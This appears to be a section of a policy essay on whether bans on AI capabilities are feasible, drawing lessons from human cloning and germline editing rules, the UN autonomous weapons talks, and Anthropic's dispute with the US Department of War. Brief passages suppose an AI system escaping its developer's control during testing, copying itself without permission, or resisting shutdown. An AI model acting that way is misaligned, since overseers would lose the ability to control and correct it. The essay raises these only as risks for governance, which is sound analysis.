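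By the autumn of 2002 about 40 countries wanted the UN treaty on human cloning to cover research, but others, including Britain, China and Singapore, would not accept this. In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the decision for two years (United Nations, 2003). Diplomats gave up on a treaty a year later. Marc Pecsteen, a Belgian negotiator, told Times Higher Education that they would look for general language that everyone could live with (*UN treaty on human cloning proves unattainable*, 2004).

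The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on human cloning on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions (United Nations (2005)). 44% of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The Assembly asked states to ban every kind of human cloning, but only "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that permits research cloning can therefore argue that its research is compatible with both.

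Several governments did more or less that. In the committee vote three weeks earlier, Britain, China and Japan had opposed the text and announced that their research policies would not change, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Singapore's delegate complained that opponents of medical research had "hijacked" a concern everyone shared. Of the two countries that had proposed the treaty, France voted against the text and Germany voted for it.

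UNESCO tried to revive the idea. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how a group of its experts recommended a binding ban in 2008, decided in 2009 that it was premature, and recommended one again in 2010. Governments could not agree, and UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011. Governments were more favourable in 2015, but Langlois found no practical progress.

Although France and Germany had postponed the harder ban, the dispute over it still blocked the easier one. Supporters of a total ban did not trust the two-step plan. An essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, argued that a second treaty would never get enough support once states had the first. The same dispute blocked legislation in the United States. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed no ban. The country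 still had no federal law against reproductive cloning, even though hardly anyone in Congress defended the practice.

### Where the norm came from

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* credits the 2005 UN declaration with establishing "a crucial global norm" against the harms of reproductive cloning, but the norm is older than that. UNESCO's members had already rejected reproductive cloning in their 1997 declaration on the human genome, in a passage the UN text quotes. Many of the states that voted against the UN declaration, such as Britain, had already banned reproductive cloning or wanted to, so the divided vote, if anything, made the norm look weaker than it was.

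The Council of Europe's binding *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits, without exceptions, any intervention intended to create a human being genetically identical to another. It came into force in 2001, and 24 of the organisation's 46 members had ratified it by November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025).

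Britain and Germany never signed the protocol, and France signed but did not ratify it, although none of the three wants cloned babies. A state can join only if it also ratifies the Council's wider convention on biomedicine, the Oviedo Convention, which forbids creating embryos for research. British law allows this research, while Germany has long found other parts of the convention too permissive. The Netherlands signed the protocol with a declaration that "human being" means someone who has been born, which would leave research cloning lawful. A ban on dangerous AI capabilities could lose members in the same way if states had to ratify a broad AI treaty to join it.

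National laws are the main limits on human cloning and germline editing. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and in 2004 its fertility regulator licensed scientists in Newcastle to clone embryos for research. Japan banned implanting cloned embryos in 2000 and decided in 2004 to let researchers make them under strict conditions. In both countries the ban on cloned babies probably made the research easier to permit, because ministers could promise that no child would result.

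Norway, by contrast, had banned reproductive cloning by 2002, when its government was asking parliament to ban therapeutic cloning too, and by 2005 it prohibited both. This sequence fits the precedent argument. But Norway's government already believed that therapeutic cloning was wrong, so the first ban may have done little to bring about the second.

### What the bans left open

Most of these laws are application limits, which ban one end use of a technology but leave research on it open. The technology has improved a great deal under them. Companies now clone pet dogs and prize cattle. In 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese team announced the birth of two cloned monkeys. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human, although cloning one would be much easier now than in 2005.

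Siv's warning has not come true so far. Laboratories in several countries have cloned human embryos, but no one is known to have carried one to term. For cloning, at least, governments could stop the use without stopping the research. Advocates of a ban on frontier AI capabilities, however, want to prevent the capabilities themselves from improving.

The rules on germline editing follow the same pattern. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. The Council of Europe reviewed the article after gene editing became practical and decided not to amend it. Its *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) explained that scientists may edit embryos for research with approval from an ethics or regulatory body, but nobody may use those embryos for procreation.

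Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, looked for national policies in 106 countries and found relevant ones in 96:

| Policy on edited embryos | For laboratory research | To start a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibits, sometimes with exceptions | 23 | 75 |
| Explicitly permits | 11 | 0 |
| No policy, or an unclear one | 62 | 21 |

More than three times as many countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo as prohibit editing embryos for research. Schwab and colleagues found a similar imbalance in rules on AI. Legislators in both fields seem to find it much easier to forbid an outcome than to forbid the work that makes it possible.

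The survey makes the bans look somewhat firmer than they are, because it counts guidelines and codes as well as laws. Two of its four authors work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing. The center's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* argues that the near-consensus among national policies suggests a global agreement may be possible. The cloning talks are a reason for doubt, because opposition to reproductive cloning was at least as broad and the treaty still failed.

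### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born the following year.

Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden this since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty. A court in Shenzhen instead convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. Legislators then made it a crime, from March 2021, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

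Volokh's theory predicts that people who see a ban flouted will support tougher enforcement, and China's response fits it. But legislators raised the penalty without widening the ban. They made implantation a crime, and scientists in China may still edit embryos in the laboratory. The scandal made front pages around the world, but it did not lead China to extend its limit on applications to research.

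Leading scientists drew the same line. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025) reports that Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing while supporting research on embryos. The organisers of a summit in Hong Kong, which opened just after the news broke, were less strict. They judged clinical trials too risky for now, but thought it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them.

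The case also shows how much an application limit depends on people's willingness to obey it. The authorities found out only after the twins were born. Such a breach may be terrible for the children involved, but it affects only a few, and governments then have years to respond. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence do not expect governments to have a chance to recover from a breach.

### Fourteen days

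Some countries do limit embryo research itself. Under the 14-day rule, scientists may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. Around this point an embryo loses the ability to split into twins. A British committee chaired by Mary Warnock recommended the limit in 1984, Parliament made it law in 1990, and other countries adopted it. The limit applies whatever the purpose of the research, even if it is to understand miscarriage.

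The 14-day rule on embryo research is a better model for a capability ban than any of the cloning laws. It applies before anyone has misused the research, and it sets a numerical threshold. Counting days is easier than judging the moral status of an embryo. Compute thresholds for frontier models also replace a difficult judgment with a quantity that is easy to count.

The 14-day rule was also a compromise. Many British politicians in the 1980s wanted to ban embryo research altogether, and the rule let scientists continue all of it before day 14. Lord Hunt may have had this in mind when he recommended Warnock's framework to the House of Lords as a model for AI. Developers have a reason to accept a threshold that explicitly permits everything below it.

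However, for three decades the rule barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to relax it grew quickly. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped prohibiting longer experiments in its guidelines and advised that committees consider them case by case. The Health Council of the Netherlands proposed a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same a year later. Meanwhile, scientists had learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells, and many of the laws do not cover these structures.

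A threshold for AI would come under this pressure much sooner. Suppose governments banned training runs more than 100 times the size of today's largest, and the largest runs grew fourfold each year. Developers would reach the limit in a little over three years. Governments might pass the ban easily because it would not restrict anyone at first, but that would be little evidence of whether they would keep it once it stopped a company from building its next model.

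### New demand for edited children

Demand for heritable editing has so far been low. Couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can usually create several embryos through IVF, test them and choose one without the disease. Editing would help only the few couples who cannot produce such an embryo, unless parents also want to change traits that are not diseases.

Some investors now expect a market for embryo editing. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing its technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for similar research. Neither company could simply start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States, because since the end of 2015 Congress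 has used its budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. The restriction lapses if Congress fails to renew it.

In May 2025 three organisations of gene therapy scientists and companies, led by the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Most of their members treat living patients, so they would lose little under a moratorium, and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in their treatments. AI companies have a similar reason to support bans on nudifier apps, but not to support a ban on frontier capabilities.

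International oversight has been weak. The World Health Organization published a governance framework for gene editing in 2021 and proposed to review it within three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (2026) found that no review had appeared by the end of 2025, and described the current rules as fragmented and largely voluntary. If editing becomes safe and parents start asking for it, we will learn much more about how strong these bans are than we have in the past 25 years.

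### Which AI bans resemble a cloning ban?

The record in biology is encouraging in some ways. Governments failed to agree on a treaty and there is no international inspectorate, yet there are only three known edited children and no known human clones. Professional norms explain much of this restraint. A scientist needs grants, colleagues, journals and a hospital, and He Jiankui, who edited the embryos, lost all of these within weeks. In 2002, Much hoped that a treaty would warn the private backers of human cloning that they were heading for "a solid reputation as an enemy of humanity". An AI researcher who builds the world's most capable model is more likely to become rich and famous than to be shunned.

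Governments also gave up little by passing these bans. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and Langlois notes that even many supporters of human cloning agreed it was too dangerous to try. By Bayes' rule, we should learn little from governments' willingness to forbid something so unsafe and so rarely wanted.

Enforcement was easier because implantation is a clear final step, and a frozen embryo can't develop into a child unless someone implants it. Implantation requires a clinic and a willing woman, and the pregnancy then lasts about nine months and produces one or two children.

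| AI rule | Closest rule in biology | What an official has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | Ban on implanting cloned embryos | Someone using a system for that purpose |
| Ban on releasing models that help make weapons | Ban on implanting edited embryos | The release of a model |
| Limit on the size of training runs | 14-day rule | A training run that passes the limit |
| Ban on developing superintelligence | Germany's ban on cloning embryos for any purpose | The research itself |

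Releasing an AI model is the closest equivalent to implanting an embryo. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does the public no harm while it stays on a secure computer, so a legislature could let companies train and study such models but forbid their release. California's SB 1047 would have worked roughly like this. The comparison is imperfect because thieves can copy a model but not an embryo, and a released model can reach millions of people in a day.

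A ban on release comes too late for a system that might escape its developer's control during testing. A government would have to stop the work earlier, as Germany does with cloned embryos. Germany has banned human embryo cloning since 1990, six years before Dolly the sheep was born and before any German laboratory or company depended on it.

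## What do the autonomous weapons talks show about AI bans in security?

Autonomous weapons, once switched on, can choose and attack a target without any further human decision. Armies already use some of them, so it is too late for governments to ban them in advance, as Germany did with embryo cloning. Diplomats have discussed limits at the UN since 2014. These talks are a much harder test of AI bans than social scoring was, because the major powers would have to give up weapons that their generals want.

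### A convention that any member can block

Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, including the United States, Russia, China and India. The treaty's bans and limits are in five attached protocols, on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and each member chooses which protocols to join.

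Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the talks take place, decide by consensus, so one determined objector can block the other 127. The major military powers take part largely because this rule assures them that nobody will write new law about their weapons without their agreement. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions gave up on the convention because of the same rule and won their treaties elsewhere.

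### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most supporters of new law favour a two-tier approach, in which states would ban the autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a version in 2021 that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and any designed to attack people. An army could still use a system that shoots down incoming missiles, but with limits on where and for how long it operates, and with a person able to switch it off.

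States disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and decades ago Israel developed a drone that circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. A broad definition would cover these weapons, which their owners will not give up, while a narrow one might cover no existing weapon. For example, China's definition of an unacceptable weapon requires, among other things, that nobody can stop it after launch, and few commanders would want to buy such a weapon.

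A second dispute concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners introduced in 2013. Everyone agrees that a person should be involved somewhere, but that could mean an officer who studies a target for ten minutes before approving it or one who presses "yes" every few seconds. Only the first could be said to have much control. The United States has long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets each army decide what is appropriate. Negotiators in Geneva settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in drafts of the text, a compromise that each side can interpret in its own way.

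### Twelve years in Geneva

Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles do not forbid anything. At their review conference in 2021, members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

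In 2023 they gave the experts the new task of writing the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair wrote a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it after each session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states were ready to negotiate from this draft in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later.

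The experts finished in September 2026. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), all 128 countries agreed on a text that defines the weapons. But the Washington Post found that American and Russian diplomats had spent the last day removing safeguards from it. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary of the Post's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists what they took out:

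- a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably
- a requirement to consider ethics when using them
- human review, before a strike, of targets that an AI system has picked

The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains several similar safeguards. But in June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, and it had not published a new version by late September. American diplomats may not have wanted to accept safeguards that the Pentagon was about to reconsider.

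The United States and Russia agree on little else, but they cooperated in these talks. The East Asia Institute in Seoul, whose analysis appears in ifeng's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), thinks they had different motives. The Trump administration is sceptical of international oversight of AI, and Russia distrusts Western-led rules.

### The last night of the review conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban, counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

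Delegates started from a proposal by the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes a plan for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, ending with a draft protocol. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who favours a treaty, follows what happened to the wording:

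| When | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| 23 October, Schialer's proposal | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

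Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. They objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names the United States and Israel as resisting, and Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) adds India.

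The outcome is a mandate to spend two more years drafting an instrument that may or may not be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ministry has a point, because the experts could previously draft only elements of an instrument and can now draft the instrument itself. But every member keeps its veto over the contents and over whether the result becomes law. After twelve years of talks, the convention still doesn't ban armies from using any autonomous weapon.

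### The votes in New York

Supporters have done much better in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2023 vote was in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and the other two were in the full Assembly.

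| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against | Abstained | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained | For, or absent |

In October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest resolution in committee.

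Support for a ban is weaker than these majorities suggest, because the resolutions are not binding and call for little. The 2025 text encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" and to finish the draft elements. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), written after the committee vote, called this disappointing. The 98 states that wanted binding rules in Geneva are a better measure of support. They make up about half of the UN's members, well above Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third, but do not include the United States or Russia.

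Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough and complained in 2023 that the resolution undermined the work in Geneva. India also prefers the CCW to other forums and thinks a binding instrument would be premature. The United States voted for the resolutions under President Biden and against them under President Trump, but neither administration wanted a treaty. Biden's officials promoted a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI instead.

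China's position comes closest to separating uses from capabilities. In 2018 its delegation said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Because China also defines these weapons narrowly, its arms makers could continue almost everything they are doing under such a ban. Even so, this ban on use is the only ban that any of the four has endorsed in principle.

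### Why the laser ban was a poor model

The campaign's founders had good reason to begin with the CCW. In 1995 its members banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It does not cover developing or making them. The United States had been working on lasers that could damage eyesight, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale in 1995, so states gave up something of value by accepting the ban. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined the protocol.

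The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared this campaign with the ones against landmines and autonomous weapons. In a 2021 article they argued that Stop Killer Robots had copied a strategy that did not suit autonomous weapons.

Blinding lasers were a single, recognisable kind of weapon with a horrifying effect, and armies could give them up while keeping the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, from a small drone to a submarine. It lets weapons act faster and keep fighting when the enemy jams radio links. Campaigners also have no distinctive injury to publicise, since an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one.

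Rosert and Sauer also criticised the campaign's main argument, that machines cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Better software could remove this objection, as it did in Virginia's debate on facial recognition. Rosert and Sauer thought the claim that a machine should never decide to kill a person would last longer, because it doesn't depend on error rates. They advised campaigners to seek a duty to keep human control over the use of force, which avoids defining a forbidden class of weapon. They also suggested that campaigners consider leaving the CCW.

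Supporters have since taken much of this advice. The two-tier approach regulates all forms of autonomy, and the Red Cross and the UN have begun to speak in moral terms. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning in August that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The better argument still did not persuade Russia or the United States, so the military value of autonomy probably matters more than the campaign's message.

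A ban on autonomous weapons would also be hard to verify. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco points out that algorithms, unlike chemical stockpiles, leave few physical traces. An army could show inspectors a drone that needs a pilot and install autonomous software the next day. Trabucco also cites the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. Several colonial powers maintained that it covered only wars between European nations, and the ban had no means of enforcement. She concludes that attempts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power.

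### Did bans on civilian AI help?

Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty do not seem to have relied on the civilian AI bans, though they should have been able to if the precedent argument worked in security. Publicly, they argue from humanitarian law, human dignity and the danger of an arms race. Stop Killer Robots does connect weapons with civilian technology through "digital dehumanisation", its term for machines reducing people to data, but that argument is about a shared harm and doesn't need any existing ban. The EU's AI Act would be an awkward precedent in any case, because it exempts military systems.

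The votes of EU members offer a rough test. All 27 were bound by the AI Act when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2024, although the Act's prohibitions had yet to take effect. Twenty-two voted for the resolution, while Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained. All five border Russia or Ukraine, but so do Finland, Hungary and Slovakia, which voted in favour. Geography therefore doesn't fully explain the split, but it explains more than a law that all 27 share. In December 2025, only Poland of the five still abstained.

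No major military power appears to have changed its position on autonomous weapons because of a civilian AI ban. The United States moved away from restrictions after the EU's prohibitions took effect, almost certainly because it had a new president.

The campaign against autonomous weapons has more clearly influenced other AI campaigns. The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter against these weapons in 2015, ten years before its statement on superintelligence, and its president, Max Tegmark, criticised the outcome in Geneva. The Global Call also includes autonomous weapons among its examples of red lines. A campaign can therefore recruit and train people for the next one even if it never wins its own ban. It is less clear that these people have learned how to win, since the weapons campaign has not yet won a ban.

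### A treaty without the military powers

Løvold concludes that states wanting legal rules will have to look outside the CCW. A group of willing governments could write a treaty on their own, as with landmines, or the General Assembly could authorise negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The Assembly has taken a small step in this direction. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that that year's resolution set up talks in New York, open for the first time to every UN member. Representatives of 96 states attended in May 2025. But the next resolution did not provide for more talks in New York, because its sponsors chose to support the process in Geneva. That choice will be harder to defend now that Geneva has produced so little.

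Austria, which has sponsored the resolutions, may lead the next attempt. Its parliament's foreign affairs committee voted unanimously on 30 November 2026 for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). No government is known to have invited others to negotiate a separate treaty yet.

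Such a treaty could be much stricter than anything Russia would accept. It would also protect its members less than the landmine treaty does, because giving up autonomous drones does not stop a neighbour from attacking with them. Several governments that vote for resolutions might therefore hesitate to sign the treaty, particularly in eastern Europe.

Stigma might still restrain states that don't join a treaty, as it did the United States with landmines. But landmines were becoming less important to the United States, whereas militaries are rapidly expanding their use of autonomous systems in Ukraine and elsewhere. A treaty now would have to turn opinion against weapons that many people see as helping Ukraine survive.

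### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one point, that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Campaigners value the statement because it came from the two countries that matter most for frontier AI and concerned their most dangerous weapons.

The commitment does not bind either country. The two governments published their own summaries of the meeting and signed no treaty. They did not define human control or arrange any way to check for it, and a later president can drop the commitment without breaking the law.

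The commitment also required them to give up very little. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, and it is hard to imagine a leader wanting to hand that power to a machine. Under the statement, both countries can still use AI to detect missile launches or recommend a response. A president with six minutes to decide might hold the final authority while relying almost entirely on an AI system's output.

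The General Assembly tested the commitment in December 2025 with a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), but not China.

These votes suggest that a major power will more readily describe its own policy in a press statement than let other countries turn it into a demand. They do not prove that the United States has abandoned what Biden affirmed in Lima. The resolution covered much more than the decision to launch, and it referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear-armed states dislike seeing in any text.

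### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's limits on military use led to an open conflict with its customer, the US Department of War. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, demanded that the company let his department use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had accepted most military work but would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the demand on 26 February, a day before Hegseth's deadline.

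Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to replace them. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms connected to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said it had similar red lines, but it accepted the "lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had rejected.

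Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

The department consistently said it did not want to carry out mass domestic surveillance or use AI in weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about who had the right to forbid them. This is discouraging for advocates of bans, because the department resisted limits even on things it said it didn't want to do, objecting to an outsider setting them. Russia and the United States have resisted UN limits in much the same way.

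Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not draw a moral red line against them and accepted that they might one day be important for national defence. A company that bases its limit on reliability may lift it once its models improve.

The limit did not stop the US military from using Claude in combat. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which also summarises the Washington Post's report, says that the military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, an average of one every minute and a half. Many officers can check targets at the same time, so this rate doesn't show how carefully they checked each one. But it does show why it was worth fighting to keep the human review that the United States and Russia removed from the UN text.

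Anthropic's refusal, despite serious consequences for the company, changed what one supplier would sell and may have made it more awkward for others to sell without conditions. But like IBM with facial recognition, Anthropic could not stop the customer from going to a competitor, because only a law could have done that.

### From weapons to capabilities

Limits on autonomous weapons are mostly use bans. Under the two-tier approach, a state could train any model, including one that recognises tanks or flies a drone, as long as it did not build the model into a forbidden weapon. Governments have refused even this limit. A ban on the underlying capability would restrict states much more, so a sceptic can reasonably expect governments to refuse that too.

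The failure should still lower our expectations only a little. The earlier calculation from Bayes' rule gave a 30% chance that a major power would accept a binding and verified limit on an AI system its armed forces wanted if capability bans are feasible, and a 5% chance if they are not. No major power has done so in these talks. Starting again from a 10% probability that capability bans are feasible:

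P(feasible given no such limit) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.925 ≈ 0.08

The estimate falls only from 10% to about 8%, because such an agreement was unlikely in either case. The consensus rule makes the failure even less informative, because Russia alone could have blocked the binding rules that roughly 100 states wanted.

The talks are also better evidence about some capability bans than others. An autonomous weapon serves the state that owns it, and so would a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into enemy networks. Governments will probably defend that capability as stubbornly as they defend autonomous drones. A system that copies itself without permission, or that nobody can shut down, also threatens its owner. The Lima statement was weak, but it concerned a danger of this kind, since neither president would gain from a machine that could start a nuclear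 war without him. Rival powers may be able to agree on limits that protect their own control if they believe the danger is real and can check that the other side is complying.

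## Why might a capability ban be harder to win than a use ban?

Sceptics of the precedent argument usually argue first that a capability ban would cost companies more. The EU's ban on social scoring cost European companies very little, while a capability ban would stop the richest AI companies from building the product their investors are paying for.

### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread thinly over many. People with a lot at stake hire lobbyists and follow every clause of a bill, while people with a little at stake rarely notice it. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) he gave each combination a name:

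| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's name | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people | Many people | Majoritarian politics | A ban on social scoring |
| Many people | A few | Client politics | Tax breaks for data centres |
| A few | Many people | Entrepreneurial politics | A capability ban |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Copyright disputes between publishers and AI developers |

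Social scoring fits its row only roughly, because the few firms and agencies that scored people did lose something, though not enough to make them organise. A capability ban, by contrast, would make everyone a little safer, but perhaps a dozen companies would lose a great deal.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune. Early that year, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined $650 billion or so in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips. A ban on more capable models would not cut OpenAI's current revenue, because the company could keep selling the models it has. But The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Investors accept such losses because they expect much better models later.

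The industry also spends heavily on politics, whereas nobody spent on this scale to defend social scoring. Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised about $125 million that year for the 2026 midterm elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

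Wilson argued that a policy entrepreneur can beat concentrated interests by using a scandal to get the attention of a public that had ignored the issue. In 1966 the US Congress passed federal safety standards for cars after the campaigner Ralph Nader attacked the industry and General Motors had private detectives investigate him. But the carmakers could comply by selling safer cars, while a company under a capability ban would have no legal version of the forbidden model to sell.

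The companies are also divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. An analysis by Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms and the pro-safety groups did well, although AI seems to have decided few races. A ban that binds every developer also spares each of them the cost of keeping up with the others. When Congress banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio in 1971, American tobacco companies saved a lot of money because they no longer had to outspend their rivals.

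### Rivalry between states

A country that gives up frontier models while its rival keeps building them may fall behind in cyberattack, weapons design and economic growth, whereas France loses almost nothing if it forbids social scoring and China allows it. Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though his summit with President Xi Jinping had made progress (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

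Campaigners reply that every state would lose from AI that nobody can control. A simple model shows what must be true for this reply to hold. Suppose two powers have agreed to a ban and each is deciding whether to obey it.

- A is the advantage a power gets from building the system. It either pulls ahead of a rival that obeys or avoids falling behind one that cheats.
- p is the chance that building the system causes a disaster, whoever builds it.
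- D is the damage each power would suffer in the disaster.
- c is the chance that the rival obeys.

Breaking the ban gains A whatever the rival does. Obeying prevents the disaster only if the rival obeys too, so it is worth c × p × D. A power should therefore obey if:

c × p × D > A

Suppose A is 10 and D is 1,000. If both governments put the chance of disaster at 1%, neither has a reason to obey the ban, even if it is certain that the other will. At 2%, each needs to be more than 50% confident that the other will obey, and at 5%, more than 20% confident. A frightening incident would raise their estimates of the chance of disaster, and inspections would raise their confidence in each other.

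Most of the disagreement is about A. Browne argues that no state gains from uncontrollable AI, which amounts to setting A at zero, and then even a small risk justifies a ban. Someone who expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world thinks A is about as large as D, and then no values of c and p can satisfy the condition. In the model, both powers are also equally likely to cause a disaster, but an American official who trusts American developers more than Chinese ones may think the safest course is to build superintelligence first.

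For a ban on social scoring, A is close to zero because scoring citizens adds little to a country's power.

### The benefits a ban gives up

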